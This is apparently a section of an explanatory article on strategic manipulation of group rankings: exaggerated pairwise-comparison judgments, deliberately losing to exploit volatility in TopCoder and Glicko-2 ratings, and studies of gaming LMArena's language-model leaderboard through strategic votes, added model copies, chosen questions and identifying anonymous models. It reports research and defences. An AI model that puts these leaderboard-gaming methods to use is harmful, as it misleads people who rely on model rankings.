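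One lobbyist would have been enough to put option 2 ahead, since it leads by 0.326 to 0.302 with only the first of the two added. The six honest experts thought option 1 only slightly better than option 2, by ratios between 1.03 and 1.34, while this lobbyist favoured option 2 by a ratio of 5.7. People who honestly report a moderate difference have little influence against someone who exaggerates.

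Saaty's consistency ratio offers limited protection against manipulation, because a judge can favour one option by multiplying all its comparisons with the others by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Kułakowski and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Sasaki, who found very few situations in which honest comparisons are a judge's best strategy whatever the other judges do.

Kułakowski and colleagues propose two defences. One gives less weight to judges whose priorities are far from the group's. The other gives less weight to judges who are less consistent than average, on the theory that people find it hard to keep a set of lies consistent when they answer quickly and in random order. The first defence would also reduce the influence of an honest judge who disagrees with the majority, including one who knows something the others don't. The second would reduce the influence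 of an honest judge who is careless, but not that of a liar who is careful enough to stay consistent.

In later work, Strada, Ernst and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to recognise three simple kinds of manipulation, and reported considerable success on artificial data (*Detection of decision-making manipulation in the pairwise comparisons method*). *Establishing a leader in a pairwise comparisons method* (2024) proposes an index of how hard a given ranking is to manipulate. A group could use it to check whether its ranking is easy to manipulate without accusing anyone.

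### Protecting a rating

In TrueSkill, players influence their ratings through the games they choose to play and how hard they try. Herbrich and colleagues observed that Xbox players often saw the displayed rating as a reward or a punishment. Some tried to protect or raise it by giving up playing, choosing opponents carefully or cheating.

A player who reaches the top of a TrueSkill leaderboard can protect their rating by no longer playing, because TrueSkill updates a player's estimated skill (μ) and uncertainty (σ) only when they play. Glicko increases the uncertainty of an absent player's rating, so a leaderboard that subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the rating would gradually lower them.

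Choosing opponents is less obviously effective, because no choice raises a player's μ on average if TrueSkill's forecasts are right. It helps only when the player can spot opponents whose ratings are too high, such as friends who earned their ratings by playing together and are now playing apart.

### When losing pays

Some rating systems have given players a reason to lose. Glicko-2 and the system used by TopCoder, a site for programming contests, estimate each player's *volatility*, or how much their performances vary. An erratic record suggests that the old rating is a poor guide, so the higher a player's volatility, the more each new result changes their rating. A player who sometimes loses on purpose becomes more volatile, and later wins can then add more than the losses took away. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* reports that people discovered this in TopCoder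 and the game Pokémon Go.

Deliberately coming last in some contests can raise a programmer's final rating by hundreds of points. EbTech (2021), in *We broke Topcoder ratings*, applied TopCoder's formula to the contest results of a programmer known as tourist. The real results gave a final rating of 3,284. A simulation in which tourist deliberately came last in some of the contests gave 3,807.

TrueSkill doesn't track volatility. In its two-player formulas, a surprising loss reduces σ by more than an expected win does, so later wins count for less. A loss can still raise the displayed rating, μ − 3σ, by reducing σ. In the earlier example, the newcomer's displayed rating rose from 0 to 1.2 after a loss to an established player, but a win would have raised it far more.

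Ebtekar and Liu designed a rating system called Elo-MMR and proved that players never benefit from losing. After each contest, it estimates how well a player performed from the lists of people they beat and lost to. The player's rating is a kind of average of these performances, in which older ones gradually lose weight at a rate that doesn't depend on how good they were. Elo-MMR still moves inconsistent players' ratings faster, but finishing higher in any past contest could only have raised a player's current rating.

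The proof holds fixed which contests everyone entered, the other players' ratings and their order relative to each other. It therefore doesn't cover players who skip contests to protect a rating, as some did on Xbox, or who lose to help a friend or get easier opponents. Ebtekar and Liu write that people believe TrueSkill also rewards players for doing their best, but that nobody has proved it.

### Leaderboards of language models

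Public leaderboards combine the problems of elections and rating systems, because strangers supply the votes, companies submit the competitors, and a high rank is worth money. A Bradley–Terry fit to such votes is implicitly a Borda count, so Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues expected it to have the Borda count's weaknesses. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), they tested this on about 100,000 votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), covering 55 language models.

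| Type of manipulation | Limit in the test | Largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic votes | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Added copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Questions in a language that suits the model | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies and questions together | Both limits | 45 places |

The first two weaknesses also exist in elections. A vote between two other models can help the favoured model by pulling down a close rival, just as falsely ranking C second helped B against A. Adding copies helps the favoured model if it does better against them than its rivals do. With ten copies, one model rose from 19th place to 4th, although gains of one to seven places were more typical.

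In the third type, every vote can be honest, but the questions are no longer a fair sample of what people ask. This has no close parallel in an ordinary Borda election. As few as 500 extra votes on chosen questions changed the rank of some models.

The largest gains are unusual, and 10,000 votes is about a tenth of the data. But gains of two or three places took less than 2 per cent of the votes, or about 2,000. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2 per cent would be more than 100,000. Its code and search rankings are closer in size to the test data, so they are easier to manipulate.

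The researchers didn't try any of this on the live site. Their main results also assume that a strategic voter can tell which models produced the two unnamed answers. The researchers show that this is often possible, with precision above 80 per cent for models with public weights and somewhat lower accuracy for the rest.

The researchers tested one defence, which borrows Nauru's idea of giving less weight to lower places. LMArena's voters don't submit rankings, so the researchers ranked the models by their head-to-head records and gave less weight to wins by models further down. This cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The defence therefore limits large jumps but not small ones. It also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating.

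Fleisig and colleagues write that strategic voting and nomination seem far less effective in Nauru than in Kiribati, citing Reilly among others. Reilly's conclusion about Nauru was more cautious. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest requiring voters to log in, limiting submissions of similar models and giving equal weight to different kinds of question, but they didn't test these measures.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest change that would give a leaderboard a new leader. In a set of 57,477 votes from the same site, reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough. The last figure is the most relevant because an outsider can add votes but can't reverse or delete them.

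Nine added votes were enough to change the leader even when each went to the higher-scoring model in its pair. The top two models must therefore have been almost tied, and a few more ordinary votes could also have changed their order. On three of the seven data sets, adding votes equal to 5 per cent of the total never changed the leader.

A site can partly protect itself by not treating such near-ties as real differences. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the test, counting two models as having swapped places only if their 95 per cent confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average, although several of the rankings still failed within the 5 per cent limit.
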